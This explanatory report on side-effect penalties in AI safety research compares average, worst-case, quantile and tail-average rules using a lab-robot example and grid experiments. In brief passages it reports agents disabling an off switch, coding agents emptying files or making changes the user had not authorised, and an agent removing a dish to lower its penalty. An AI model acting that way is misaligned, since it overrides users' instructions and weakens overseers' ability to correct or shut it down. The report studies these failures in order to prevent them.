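# Average or worst-case harm: how side-effect penalties should weigh other agents' possible goals

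## What does a side-effect penalty over possible goals measure?

A side-effect penalty is a term in an artificial agent's reward that lowers its score when the agent changes its surroundings in ways its task did not call for. AI safety researchers took up such penalties in the mid-2010s because a designer can usually say what a machine should do but can rarely list everything it should leave alone. In one family of penalties, the designer writes down goals that other people might have, and the penalty grows as those goals become harder to reach. The designer doesn't know which goal is the real one, so the calculation gives many possible losses, but the agent's reward must be a single number.

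### Rewards, policies and values

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, which doors are open, and whether the vase is intact. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to what happened. A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, for every state.

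Rewards arrive over time, so the model also needs a way to add them up. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, use the textbook definition: the value of a state under a policy is the sum of rewards the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

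where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes two steps late counts for 81% of its face value. The function V, which gives every state its value, is the value function. Under the best possible policy, it gives the most that anyone could still hope to collect from that state.

The reward function in this definition need not be the agent's own. Alamdari and colleagues imagine a robot chef in the shared kitchen of a student dormitory. If the robot uses up the milk, the kitchen's value falls for a student who wanted milk but stays the same for one who wanted to boil an egg. A goal's attainable value is how well it can still be achieved from a given state, and the penalties discussed here compare attainable values.

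### What a task reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration, in which a robot has to carry a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the shortest path. If the reward depends only on how quickly the box gets across, the robot gets a higher reward for breaking the vase than for going around it, however little time this saves. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and no list of such penalties is ever complete.

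Two other points in that paper shaped later work. The first is that side effects tend to be bad on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them. The second is that side effects are a proxy for harm to other people's interests, so a change that everybody welcomes needs no penalty.

The problem also arises with real software agents. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, tested coding agents built on large language models. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines, and does not append the same content again on a second run. An agent met the last condition by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. Across 150 tasks, the agents completed about 95% correctly, but only 37% both correctly and without the harm being tested for. The 37% figure is a poor guide to ordinary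 use, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which some weaker agent had already caused the harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers email, calendar and ticket work with 11 models. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included a change the user had not authorised. Excluding deliberately ambiguous requests, the share was 4.1%. These tasks also contain traps, and the scoring checks whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused damage.

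A direct penalty can substantially reduce harm that a designer can recognise. In *RLVP* (2026), agents that learned from outcome rewards alone solved system-administration and customer-service tasks, but on nearly every attempt they broke rules such as the requirement to check a precondition before acting. Penalising violations brought the rate close to zero, and the agents took about as many actions as before. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Penalising favours that hurt an absent team cut the harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases set up as traps, but the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Both penalties require someone to specify beforehand what counts as harm, whereas a penalty over possible goals is meant for cases where nobody has done so.

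### From possible goals to one number

The construction starts with a list of possible goals. A goal can be a reward function or just a state that somebody might want to bring about, such as a free workbench. The designer gives each goal i a probability pᵢ, and these probabilities form the goal distribution.

For each goal, the designer then compares the attainable value after the agent's action with the attainable value under a baseline, the course of events against which harm is measured. The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but it can give the agent an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with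 this baseline can lower its penalty by taking the dish away. Comparing with what would have happened had the agent never acted removes that incentive but can create another. An agent whose task is to save a vase from falling off a belt may take the vase off, collect the reward, and put it back, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

A third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. Each effect then counts once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing its own work. But in an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door again. The stepwise penalty applies when the door opens, whether or not the agent later shuts it, so the agent has no reason to shut it. Doing nothing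 is also dangerous for some machines, such as a car on a motorway, an example from *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans). In the example below, the agent makes a single decision and can safely wait, so waiting serves as the baseline and these complications don't arise.

The loss for goal i is the drop in its attainable value relative to the baseline, or zero if there is no drop:

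Lᵢ(a) = max(0, Vᵢ(after waiting) − Vᵢ(after action a)).

A penalty can count only drops in attainable value, or it can count every change, up or down. One argument for counting every change is that an agent that expects people to switch it off can raise its attainable values by disabling the switch, and a drop-only rule attaches no penalty to that. In the 2018 experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, when the baseline was doing nothing from the start, agents disabled an off switch under drop-only penalties but not under penalties on any change. Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalizing every change discourages improvements. For harm to other people, drops are the natural thing to count, since nobody is worse off because a goal became easier.

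So far there is one loss per goal. A combining rule F turns them into a single penalty, and the agent then maximises

score(a) = r(a) − λ · F(L₁(a), …, Lₙ(a); p₁, …, pₙ),

where r(a) is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. The weight is an exchange rate. At λ = 1, one unit of penalty cancels one unit of task reward. It also allows for side effects that are worth having. Krakovna and colleagues use an omelette to make the point: the penalty should outweigh the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs.

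The penalty's weight is hard to set. If it is too small, the agent still causes side effects, and if it is too large, the agent doesn't do its task. Lindner and colleagues note that the useful range can be narrow. Designers usually start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. If they reduce it in fixed steps, they may skip the useful range and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

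The rest of this report is about the combining rule F. A designer might average the losses, take the largest, or average only the worst few, and these rules can lead to different actions even when the goals, probabilities and losses are the same. The choice of F has had less attention than the other decisions in designing a penalty. Lindner and colleagues divide the design into the baseline, the measure of deviation from it, and the weight. They treat combining as part of the deviation measure, where the general formula they take from earlier work is already a weighted sum over goals. That formula doesn't cover every combining rule. No fixed set of weights makes a sum equal the largest loss in every case, because the largest loss falls on different goals for different actions.

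### Averaging in the early methods

The sum has a history, and it starts with a defect in something simpler. Earlier safety methods had asked only whether the agent could get back to a reference state. On that measure any irreversible act earns the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. The relative reachability penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes every state of the environment in turn, asks how much harder the agent has made it to reach, and averages the drops:

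penalty = (1/|S|) · Σ max(0, R(baseline → s) − R(now → s)).

Here |S| is the number of states, and R is 1 for a state the agent is already in, 0 for one it can never reach, and in between for one that takes time to reach. Because the penalty is an average over states, it is larger when an action puts more of them out of reach. In a small grid environment, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner from which it could never be recovered. Neither push could be undone exactly, so the older measure gave both the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route, which pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more because it put many more states out of reach, and the agent took the longer route.

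If we read this formula as a penalty over possible goals, every state is a goal and all goals are equally probable. Krakovna and colleagues noted that people care about some states far more than others and suggested learning weights for the states from human feedback, though the penalty would still be a sum over states.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaced states with reward functions. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave the agent a set of randomly drawn auxiliary goals. For each action, they added up the absolute changes in the goals' attainable values compared with doing nothing, then divided the total by the agent's overall ability to pursue those goals. In their grid environments, reaching the target ended the episode and wiped out every auxiliary value, so the scaled penalty for finishing was 1. The score for finishing was therefore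 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

AUP required surprisingly little knowledge from its designers. It used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough to avoid the side effects tested, and none were chosen to resemble what the designers wanted. Turner and colleagues took this as support for their conjecture that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together. The conjecture also bears on whether a penalty should use the average loss or the largest loss. The two are equal if an action hurts every goal equally, so the choice matters only when an action severely harms a few goals and leaves most intact.

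In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) define the AUP penalty as an average, although they used a single random goal in most of their experiments. They distinguish their method from robust optimisation, a worst-case alternative that picks the plan with the best minimum return over a set of feasible reward functions, because they do not assume that anyone can specify that set. This is a fair reason for a method meant to work without knowledge of the true goal, but it leaves open what a designer who can specify the set should do.

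The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, also from 2020, reached the average from another direction. It treats the present task as the first of two. The second task is unknown, and the agent earns extra reward in proportion to

Σ pᵢ · Vᵢ(now),

the value it can expect to get from a task drawn at random, with all goal states equally probable. Taken alone, this rewards the agent for keeping food away from a person who is about to eat it, since some future task might involve the food. To prevent that, the method caps each value at what the baseline would have left, and in environments without chance Vᵢ(now) becomes the smaller of Vᵢ(now) and Vᵢ(baseline). The baseline value minus this smaller number is exactly the loss Lᵢ defined above. Because the agent cannot influence the baseline value, rewarding the capped value and penalising the loss come to the same thing, and the method gives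 the same incentives as relative reachability.

Uncertainty about a later task also gives a principled argument for averaging, which the first penalties lacked. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) models side effects as a game in which a human reveals the objective to the AI only after it has begun to act. The AI solves this game by maximising expected performance over the plausible objectives.

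### Whose goals become harder

All three methods measure what the agent itself can still do. Relative reachability counts the states the agent can reach, AUP measures how well the agent could pursue other rewards, and the future-task method assigns its second task to the same agent. AUP's designers chose this deliberately because they wanted to be able to correct the agent later and give it the right objective. Measuring the agent's options captures harm to others only as long as their options shrink along with the agent's. If a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the key, other people lose access, but the measure shows no loss because the robot can still get in.

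*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) made this criticism and replaced the agent's own future abilities with a probability distribution over the value functions of others. Its formulas include both an average and a worst case, which makes the choice of combining rule explicit. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also observes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options.

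Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure harm to a bystander without listing any goals. They compare how strongly the bystander's actions influence later states with how strongly they would under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. In their grid environments, an assistant that served one user reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the conditions. This measure can detect harms that reachability misses, such as when a state remains possible but no longer depends on anything the bystander does. However, it doesn't show which goal was harmed. Krakovna and colleagues raised a related objection in 2018. If an agent swaps the sushi on the belt for a vase, the amount of control over the future may stay the same, even though someone who wanted the sushi is worse off. Listing the goals keeps track of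 which ones are harmed, and a combining rule needs that information.

### A robot in a shared laboratory

Suppose a robot has to clean a laboratory before the next user arrives, with no information about who that will be or what they will want. It can do a quick clean, unplugging the freezer to reach a socket and leaving it unplugged. It can do a careful clean, which leaves the freezer running but takes longer and gets slightly in the next user's way. Or it can wait. The designer considers four goals the next user might have and estimates how much each action would lower each goal's attainable value compared with waiting.

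| | Probability | Quick clean | Careful clean | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task reward** | – | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| **Loss if the next user wants to …** | | | | |
| use the bench | 0.60 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| use the sink | 0.30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| use frozen samples | 0.08 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| study the dust exactly as it lies | 0.02 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Losses and task rewards are in the same units, and the penalty weight is 1 unless stated otherwise. The column for waiting contains only zeros because waiting is the baseline. With no penalty, the robot would choose the quick clean, which earns 8 more than the careful one, and would sacrifice the freezer as it would the vase.

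The two goals in the lower rows differ in how plausible they are and in whether they conflict with cleaning. Laboratories ordinarily keep frozen samples, and a robot can clean the room without thawing them. Wanting the dust left alone is more unusual, though an investigator might want this after a contamination incident, and any cleaning would destroy the dust.

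## How do the average, the worst case and the tail turn many losses into one penalty?

The designer of the laboratory robot has four losses and four probabilities for each action, and needs one number. Banks and engineers face the same problem, because an investment or a route across rubble also has many possible costs. They use a risk measure, which is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain the idea with an imaginary agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to convince the agency that the owner can cover whatever costs result. A relaxed agency asks for the average cost, and a very cautious one asks for the highest possible cost.

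In that story the uncertainty is about events, such as whether the robot crashes. In the laboratory, an unplugged freezer will certainly thaw, and the uncertainty is about whether anyone will mind. The same formulas apply to both. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies them to uncertainty about goals. Its agent watches someone perform a task, infers which reward functions that person might have, and must then act without knowing which one is right. That agent gets its probabilities from demonstrations, whereas the laboratory robot gets them from its designer's judgement.

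### The average and the maximum

The expected-loss penalty is

F(a) = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(a).

The average penalty is the sum of each goal's loss multiplied by its probability. With quick cleaning, the two rarer goals lose 40 each, so the penalty is 0.08 · 40 + 0.02 · 40 = 4. With careful cleaning, three goals lose 2 each and the dust goal loses 40, so the penalty is 0.98 · 2 + 0.02 · 40 = 2.76. Subtracting these from the task rewards gives scores of 26 for quick cleaning, 19.24 for careful cleaning and 0 for waiting, so the robot cleans quickly and the freezer thaws. Careful cleaning has a penalty only 1.24 lower, which doesn't make up for the 8 it loses in task reward.

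The worst-case penalty is

F(a) = max Lᵢ(a), taken over all goals with pᵢ > 0.

Under this rule, the penalty is the loss of the goal that loses most. That is 40 for either way of cleaning, so the scores are −10, −18 and 0, and the robot waits. The rule also gives the robot no reason to spare the freezer, because the dust goal alone brings the penalty to 40 and a second goal with the same loss adds nothing.

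The average depends on every probability and every loss, while the maximum is simply the largest loss among goals with nonzero probability. If the designer lowered the dust goal's probability from 2% to one in a million, the worst-case penalty for careful cleaning would still be 40, but the expected-loss penalty would fall to almost exactly 2.

### The quantile

A designer who finds the average too lax and the maximum too strict might ignore the most extreme losses and take the largest of the rest. The quantile penalty does this. In finance it goes by the name of value at risk, or VaR, and regulators have written it into banking rules. For a chosen level c, such as 95%, it is

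F(a) = min { z : P(L(a) ≤ z) ≥ c },

where P(L(a) ≤ z) is the total probability of the goals whose loss is at most z. In words, it is the smallest amount that the loss stays within with probability c.

At a level of 90%, quick cleaning has a penalty of 0, because the bench and sink goals lose nothing and together have a probability of exactly 0.90. Careful cleaning has a penalty of 2. Quick cleaning therefore scores 30 and careful cleaning 20, so the robot cleans quickly. At 95%, the penalty for quick cleaning is 40 and that for careful cleaning is still 2, so the robot cleans carefully. At 99%, both penalties are 40 and it waits. The three levels lead to three different actions, although a designer could easily think of them as degrees of the same caution.

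Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) criticise this instability in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. When the possible losses form a list instead of a smooth curve, a slight increase in the level can make the quantile jump. They also define an upper version of the quantile, in which the probability must exceed c instead of just reaching it. For quick cleaning at 90%, the ordinary version gives 0 and the upper version gives 40. Rounding in standard binary arithmetic makes 0.6 plus 0.3 slightly less than 0.9, so a program that follows the ordinary definition exactly can return 40 instead of 0.

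Another fault, which Rockafellar and Uryasev consider very serious, is that the quantile doesn't show how bad the losses beyond it are. At 95%, the penalty for careful cleaning is 2 whether the dust goal loses 40 or 4,000. Brown and colleagues reject the quantile partly because it can hide rare but catastrophic outcomes. The fault matters less when harm is all or nothing. Majumdar and Pavone accept a closely related constraint, a limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold, for events such as collisions that either happen or don't. They object to such limits when losses vary in size, as they generally do when one action makes some goals slightly harder and others impossible.

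### The tail average

The tail-average penalty replaces the loss at the edge of the tail with the average loss inside it. It is usually called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that it is the same quantity as expected shortfall, which they describe as the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases". The designer chooses a tail share s, for example 10%. With a list of goals, the calculation goes as follows. Sort the goals by loss, largest first. Go down the list until the probabilities add up to s, and if the last goal has more probability than is needed, count only the part that fits. Then average the losses over the probability collected. As a formula,

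F(a) = (1/s) · [ Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(a) + w · q ],

where q is the quantile at level 1 − s, the sum covers only the goals whose loss is greater than q, and w is whatever part of s those goals leave unfilled. This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for discrete distributions, rewritten in terms of the tail share.

With a tail share of 10%, the dust goal fills the first 2 percentage points of the tail for careful cleaning. The other 8 points can come from any goals that lose 2. The penalty is (0.02 · 40 + 0.08 · 2) / 0.10 = 9.6. For quick cleaning, the frozen-samples and dust goals fill the tail exactly and both lose 40, so the penalty is 40. The scores are −10 for quick cleaning, 12.4 for careful cleaning and 0 for waiting, so the robot cleans carefully.

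| Rule | Penalty, quick | Penalty, careful | Score, quick | Score, careful | The robot … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 | 2.76 | 26 | 19.24 | cleans quickly |
| Worst case | 40 | 40 | −10 | −18 | waits |
| Quantile, 90% | 0 | 2 | 30 | 20 | cleans quickly |
| Quantile, 95% | 40 | 2 | −10 | 20 | cleans carefully |
| Quantile, 99% | 40 | 40 | −10 | −18 | waits |
| Tail average, 10% share | 40 | 9.6 | −10 | 12.4 | cleans carefully |

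The tail average depends only on the probabilities and losses in the tail. If the dust goal lost 400 under careful cleaning instead of 40, the tail average would rise from 9.6 to 81.6, while the 95% quantile would stay at 2. If the designer moved probability from the bench goal to the sink goal, neither number would change. The tail average also has no jumps as the tail share changes. When the share shrinks from 10% to 9%, the penalty for careful cleaning rises only from 9.6 to about 10.4. The robot's choice can still switch abruptly when one score overtakes another.

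These results assume a penalty weight of 1, which is stricter for some rules than for others because the expected loss is never larger than the tail average, and the tail average is never larger than the maximum. A designer could keep the expected loss and raise the weight. At a weight of 7, the expected-loss rule gives quick cleaning a score of 2 and careful cleaning 2.68, so the robot cleans carefully. But this works only for weights between about 6.5 and 8, while with the tail average any weight between about 0.3 and 2.3 works. With the maximum, no weight makes the robot clean carefully, because both ways of cleaning have the same penalty and quick cleaning has the higher task reward.

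### Two shortcuts that give the wrong number

A simpler recipe, suggested by the name "conditional value at risk", is to average the losses beyond the quantile. This is correct for a smooth distribution of losses but usually not for a list of goals, because several goals can sit exactly at the quantile and together have more probability than the tail can hold. *Robust Motion Planning in the Presence of Estimation Uncertainty*, a 2021 robotics paper, uses the simpler recipe, defining CVaR as the mean of the losses strictly above the quantile.

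Careful cleaning is such a case. Its 90% quantile is 2, and 98% of the probability is at that value. If the designer averages only the losses strictly above 2, only the dust goal is included and the penalty is 40. If the designer averages all losses of 2 or more, every goal is included and the penalty is 2.76. The correct penalty is 9.6. For quick cleaning, the same two shortcuts give 40 and 4. The first shortcut therefore reproduces the worst-case penalties and the robot waits, while the second reproduces the expected losses and the robot cleans quickly. Either way, the designer would wrongly believe that the robot was following a rule between the average and the worst case.

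Acerbi and Tasche found this confusion in several papers of their time, and avoided the word "conditional" because of it. Brown and colleagues met the problem with goals. Inference from demonstrations usually produces a finite sample of reward functions, so they couldn't use the definition for smooth distributions. They used a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which those two had first proved for smooth distributions and extended to all others in their 2002 paper. In terms of the tail share it is

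F(a) = min over z of [ z + (1/s) · Σ pᵢ · max(0, Lᵢ(a) − z) ].

The tail penalty is the smallest total, over all thresholds z, of z plus the average excess over z divided by the tail share. For careful cleaning and a 10% share, a threshold of 0 gives 27.6, a threshold of 10 gives 16, and a threshold of 2 gives the minimum, 9.6. The best threshold is also the quantile, so one calculation gives both the penalty and the quantile. For quick cleaning, every threshold from 0 to 40 gives 40, and the two ends of that range are the ordinary and upper quantiles. The formula avoids sorting and splitting a goal by hand, and it makes planning easier.

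### What a paper's alpha means

Papers on CVaR label the level α or β, and the same letter can mean the tail share in one paper and one minus the tail share in another. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) calls β a confidence level, which usually means a number like 0.95, but in its formula β is the tail share, so β near 1 gives the average and β near 0 gives the worst case. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper, α is the loss threshold, written z above, rather than the level.

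Sign conventions also differ between papers. For losses, large numbers are bad, so researchers minimise CVaR over the upper tail, while for rewards, small numbers are bad, so they maximise CVaR over the lower tail. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) gives both forms, which differ by two minus signs.

| Work | Symbol for the level | Value for a 10% tail share | Bad outcomes are … |
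|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999 | β | 0.90 | high losses |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002 | α | 0.90 | high losses |
| Brown and colleagues | α | 0.90 | low rewards |
| Acerbi and Tasche | α | 0.10 | low profits |
| Majumdar and Pavone | α | 0.10 | high costs |
| Akella and colleagues | β | 0.10 | high costs |
| Lee and colleagues | β | 0.10 | high losses or low rewards |

Mixing up the conventions can change what the robot does. Suppose the designer wants a 10% tail but enters 0.90 into a formula that takes the tail share. The tail then covers the worst 90% of the probability, the penalties fall to 4.44 for quick cleaning and 2.84 for careful cleaning, and the robot cleans quickly. If the sign is wrong instead, the formula averages the least affected tenth of the goals. Quick cleaning then has a penalty of 0, so the robot again cleans quickly and lets the freezer thaw.

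### Coherent risk measures

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) calls a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions, which can be applied to a penalty over possible goals. If every goal loses at least as much from one action as from another, the first action's penalty must be at least as high (monotonicity). If every goal's loss rises by 5, the penalty must rise by 5 (translation invariance). If all losses double, the penalty must double (positive homogeneity). The penalty for two effects together must not exceed the sum of their separate penalties (subadditivity). The average, the maximum and the tail average meet all four conditions, but the quantile fails subadditivity. Suppose quick cleaning has two effects. It unplugs the freezer, so the frozen-samples goal loses 40, and it removes the dust, so the dust goal loses 40. At a level of 91%, unplugging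 the freezer has a penalty of 0, because 92% of the probability belongs to goals that lose nothing from it. Removing the dust also has a penalty of 0. Together, the two effects leave only 90% of the probability on unharmed goals, so the penalty is 40.

Acerbi and Tasche use a counterexample of the same form, with two bonds that default in different circumstances. In finance, subadditivity means that merging two portfolios creates no extra risk. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) points out that the things merged can also be successive parts of a process, which fits a stepwise penalty, whose total is the sum of the penalties for each step. Under a 91% quantile, a cleaning robot could unplug the freezer at one step and remove the dust at the next without any penalty. Under a coherent rule, it cannot lower its total by dividing the harm into steps, provided that the losses themselves add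 up. With the average, the penalties for the two steps are 3.2 and 0.8, which add up to the penalty of 4 for both together. With a 9% tail average, they are about 35.6 and 8.9, against 40 together. With the maximum, they total 80, against 40 together, so a stepwise penalty can count too much even under a coherent rule.

Monotonicity also rules out the average loss plus its variance, a penalty that many designers might think of first. If an action causes a loss of 40 for every goal, its penalty is 40, because the losses don't vary. A second action might cause a loss of 40 for goals that together have 90% of the probability, and no loss for the rest. The loss is no greater for any goal than under the first action, but the average is 36 and the variance is 144, so the penalty is 180.

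The other two conditions, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, are technical but convenient. The task reward is the same whichever goal is the true one, so translation invariance lets the designer either apply the rule to the losses and subtract the result from the task reward, or apply the rule to the whole score, and get the same answer. Positive homogeneity means that a penalty weight of 2 has the same effect as measuring losses in units half as large. The quantile meets both conditions.

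Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should meet two further conditions. The first is that when two losses rise and fall together, the penalty for their sum must equal the sum of their penalties. The second, law invariance, matters more here. It requires that two actions with the same probabilities of the same losses get the same penalty, whichever goals those losses fall on. All the rules in the robot's table are law-invariant, so none of them can treat a wish for undisturbed dust as less legitimate than a wish for frozen samples. A designer who believes it is less legitimate must assign it a lower probability or smaller losses.

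Coherence has influenced bank regulation. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk. But coherence does little to narrow the choice of a side-effect penalty. It rules out the quantile but allows the average, the maximum and the tail average. The laboratory robot cleans quickly under the average, waits under the maximum, and cleans carefully under the tail average.

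Akella and colleagues present a theorem that every coherent measure equals the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. For the expected-loss penalty, the set contains only the designer's distribution. For the worst-case penalty, it contains every distribution over the listed goals, including one that makes the dust goal certain. For a 10% tail average, it contains the distributions in which no goal has more than ten times its original probability. The dust goal can then rise from 2% to 20%, and the penalty for careful cleaning is 0.20 · 40 + 0.80 · 2, which is again 9.6. Choosing between the three rules therefore also means choosing how far the designer's probabilities might be wrong: not at all, by a factor of up to ten, or without limit.

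## What did agents do when trained under the average and under the worst case?

The robot's choices so far come from arithmetic alone. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues trained simulated agents under both the average and the worst case.

One agent learns, and all the others follow fixed policies. The learning agent acts first and alone, until its episode ends in a terminal state, such as having left the room. The others then act in the surroundings it left behind, like the next student in the shared kitchen or the next user after the laboratory robot. The learning agent has a finite list of value functions, each with a probability. The list can describe several people, one person with several possible goals, or a mixture.

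At every step the agent receives its own task reward multiplied by a weight, α₁. At the last step it also receives

γ · α₂ · F(V₁(end), …, Vₙ(end); p₁, …, pₙ),

where Vᵢ(end) is the value of the final state under the i-th value function and α₂ is the weight on others. With α₁ set to 1, α₂ does the job of the penalty weight λ, though the extra term is now a reward for leaving things in good order.

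Since that term arrives only at the end, and the others' values are often negative, an agent might try to put it off by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't help the agent under the average if there is no discounting, every step gives it a negative reward, and it can finish. An endless episode then has a score of negative infinity. The same argument covers the worst case, because the final term is still finite.

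### Three functions

For F, Alamdari and colleagues consider three possibilities:

- expected future return: Σ pᵢ · Vᵢ(end)
- worst-case future return: min Vᵢ(end), over all value functions with pᵢ > 0
- capped expected return: Σ pᵢ · min(Vᵢ(end), Vᵢ(start))

In their 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues suggest using the worst case to avoid rare disastrous outcomes. A third function has a cap because the other two also reward the agent for helping. In one of their kitchens, for example, the agent turned on an oven it didn't need so that the next cook wouldn't have to wait. The cap, which is the same kind used in the future-task method, removes that reward and leaves the expected-loss penalty, measured against the starting state. But the cap applies to each value function separately, so if one value function stands for several people, the agent can still harm one of them and make up for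 it by helping another.

There is no capped version of the worst case, and the lowest final value differs from the largest loss. Suppose each of the laboratory's four goals has an attainable value of 100 if the robot waits, and the lowest value after either kind of cleaning is 60. With both weights at 1 and no discounting, quick cleaning scores 90, careful cleaning 82 and waiting 100, so the robot waits, as it did under the worst-case penalty. Now add a fifth, nearly hopeless goal, such as using a microscope the laboratory doesn't own, with an attainable value of 5 whatever the robot does. The lowest value is then 5 for every action. The scores become 35, 27 and 5, so the robot cleans quickly and lets the freezer thaw. Under the worst-case penalty it would still wait, because the microscope goal loses nothing and the largest loss is still 40. Without a baseline, a worst-case rule can therefore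 make an agent disregard every goal except the most hopeless one.

### Where to leave the doll

The experiment that compares all three functions takes place in a small grid with six agents and a doll. Each agent's goal is to enter at its own entry point, play with the doll, leave it somewhere for the next agent, and exit where it entered. Each step gives a reward of −1. Agent 1 is the learner. Its list contains one value function for each of the six agents, all equally probable. The weights are α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, so agent 1 gains by taking up to ten extra steps to save the others one step on average.

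| Final reward | Where agent 1 leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| None | Nowhere: it takes the doll along |
| Agent 1's own future values only | At its own entry point |
| Expected future return | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst-case future return | Where the longest distance to any agent is shortest |
| Capped expected return | Where it found it |

The second row is a comparison modelled on the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, but without that method's baseline. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, an earlier workshop paper by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, reports the same placements with a weight of 5.

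A corridor with made-up distances shows the difference. Five agents' doors are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps from one end, the sixth agent's door is at step 14, and the doll is at step 9. The average distance from a door to the doll is about 6.7 steps, and the longest is 9. If agent 1 carries the doll to step 2, the average falls to 3, the lowest possible, but the longest distance rises to 12, for the sixth agent. If agent 1 carries it to step 7 instead, the longest distance falls to 7, the lowest possible, and the average is about 5.3.

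Both moves leave the sixth agent worse off, since it started only 5 steps from the doll. The worst-case rule doesn't protect it because another agent had the longest walk at the start. Much the same seems to have happened in the grid. Alamdari and colleagues explain that agent 1 leaves the doll alone under the capped function because moving it would harm agent 6. By that account, agent 1 did harm agent 6 under both uncapped functions, and the baseline protected agent 6 under the capped function.

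A capped worst case would have led to the same behaviour here as the capped average. Leaving the doll in place harms nobody, so both rules give it zero penalty. For any other position, the largest loss is at least as big as the average loss, so if the average is enough to stop agent 1 from moving the doll, the largest loss is too. The experiment therefore distinguishes the average from the worst case only when both also reward help, and it does not show how they compare as penalties for harm alone.

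### Where to leave the key

A second experiment uses only the average and shows how it interacts with the weight. The learning agent has to fetch a key, collect a package from a locked mail room, and leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents, A to E, are equally likely to want a package later. Room 1 is nearest, but only C and D can enter it. Everyone except E can enter Room 2. The common area is farthest away and open to all five. The final reward is α₂ multiplied by the share of the five agents who can reach the key.

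With α₂ = 1, the agent left the key in Room 1, where 40% of the possible users could reach it. With α₂ = 5, it chose Room 2, which 80% could reach, and with α₂ = 25, it walked to the common area, which all of them could reach.

Moving the key from Room 2 to the common area gives E access and raises the share by 20 percentage points. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1, so this gain is worth one step at a weight of 5 and five steps at a weight of 25. The agent made the detour only at the higher weight, so the detour must take between one and five steps. At the lower weight, the agent shut out one possible user in five to save at most five steps.

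Alamdari and colleagues didn't train an agent under the worst case, but the formula determines what it would do. Rooms 1 and 2 each shut someone out, so the lowest access is zero in both, and only the common area gets any credit. The agent would use Room 1 at a low weight and the common area at a high weight. It would never choose Room 2, because the rule gives no credit for letting in A and B while E is locked out.

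### Tests with a single value function

Most of the other experiments in *Be Considerate* can't distinguish the average rule from the worst-case rule, because the agent is certain which value function is the true one, and the average of a single number is also its minimum. They do support using other people's value functions. In one kitchen scenario, cooking contaminates the room and the next cook has an allergy. An agent trained on its own future values took one extra step to clean, which would have been enough for itself but left the next cook unable to cook. When trained on the next cook's values, the agent took two extra steps to disinfect, and the next cook lost nothing.

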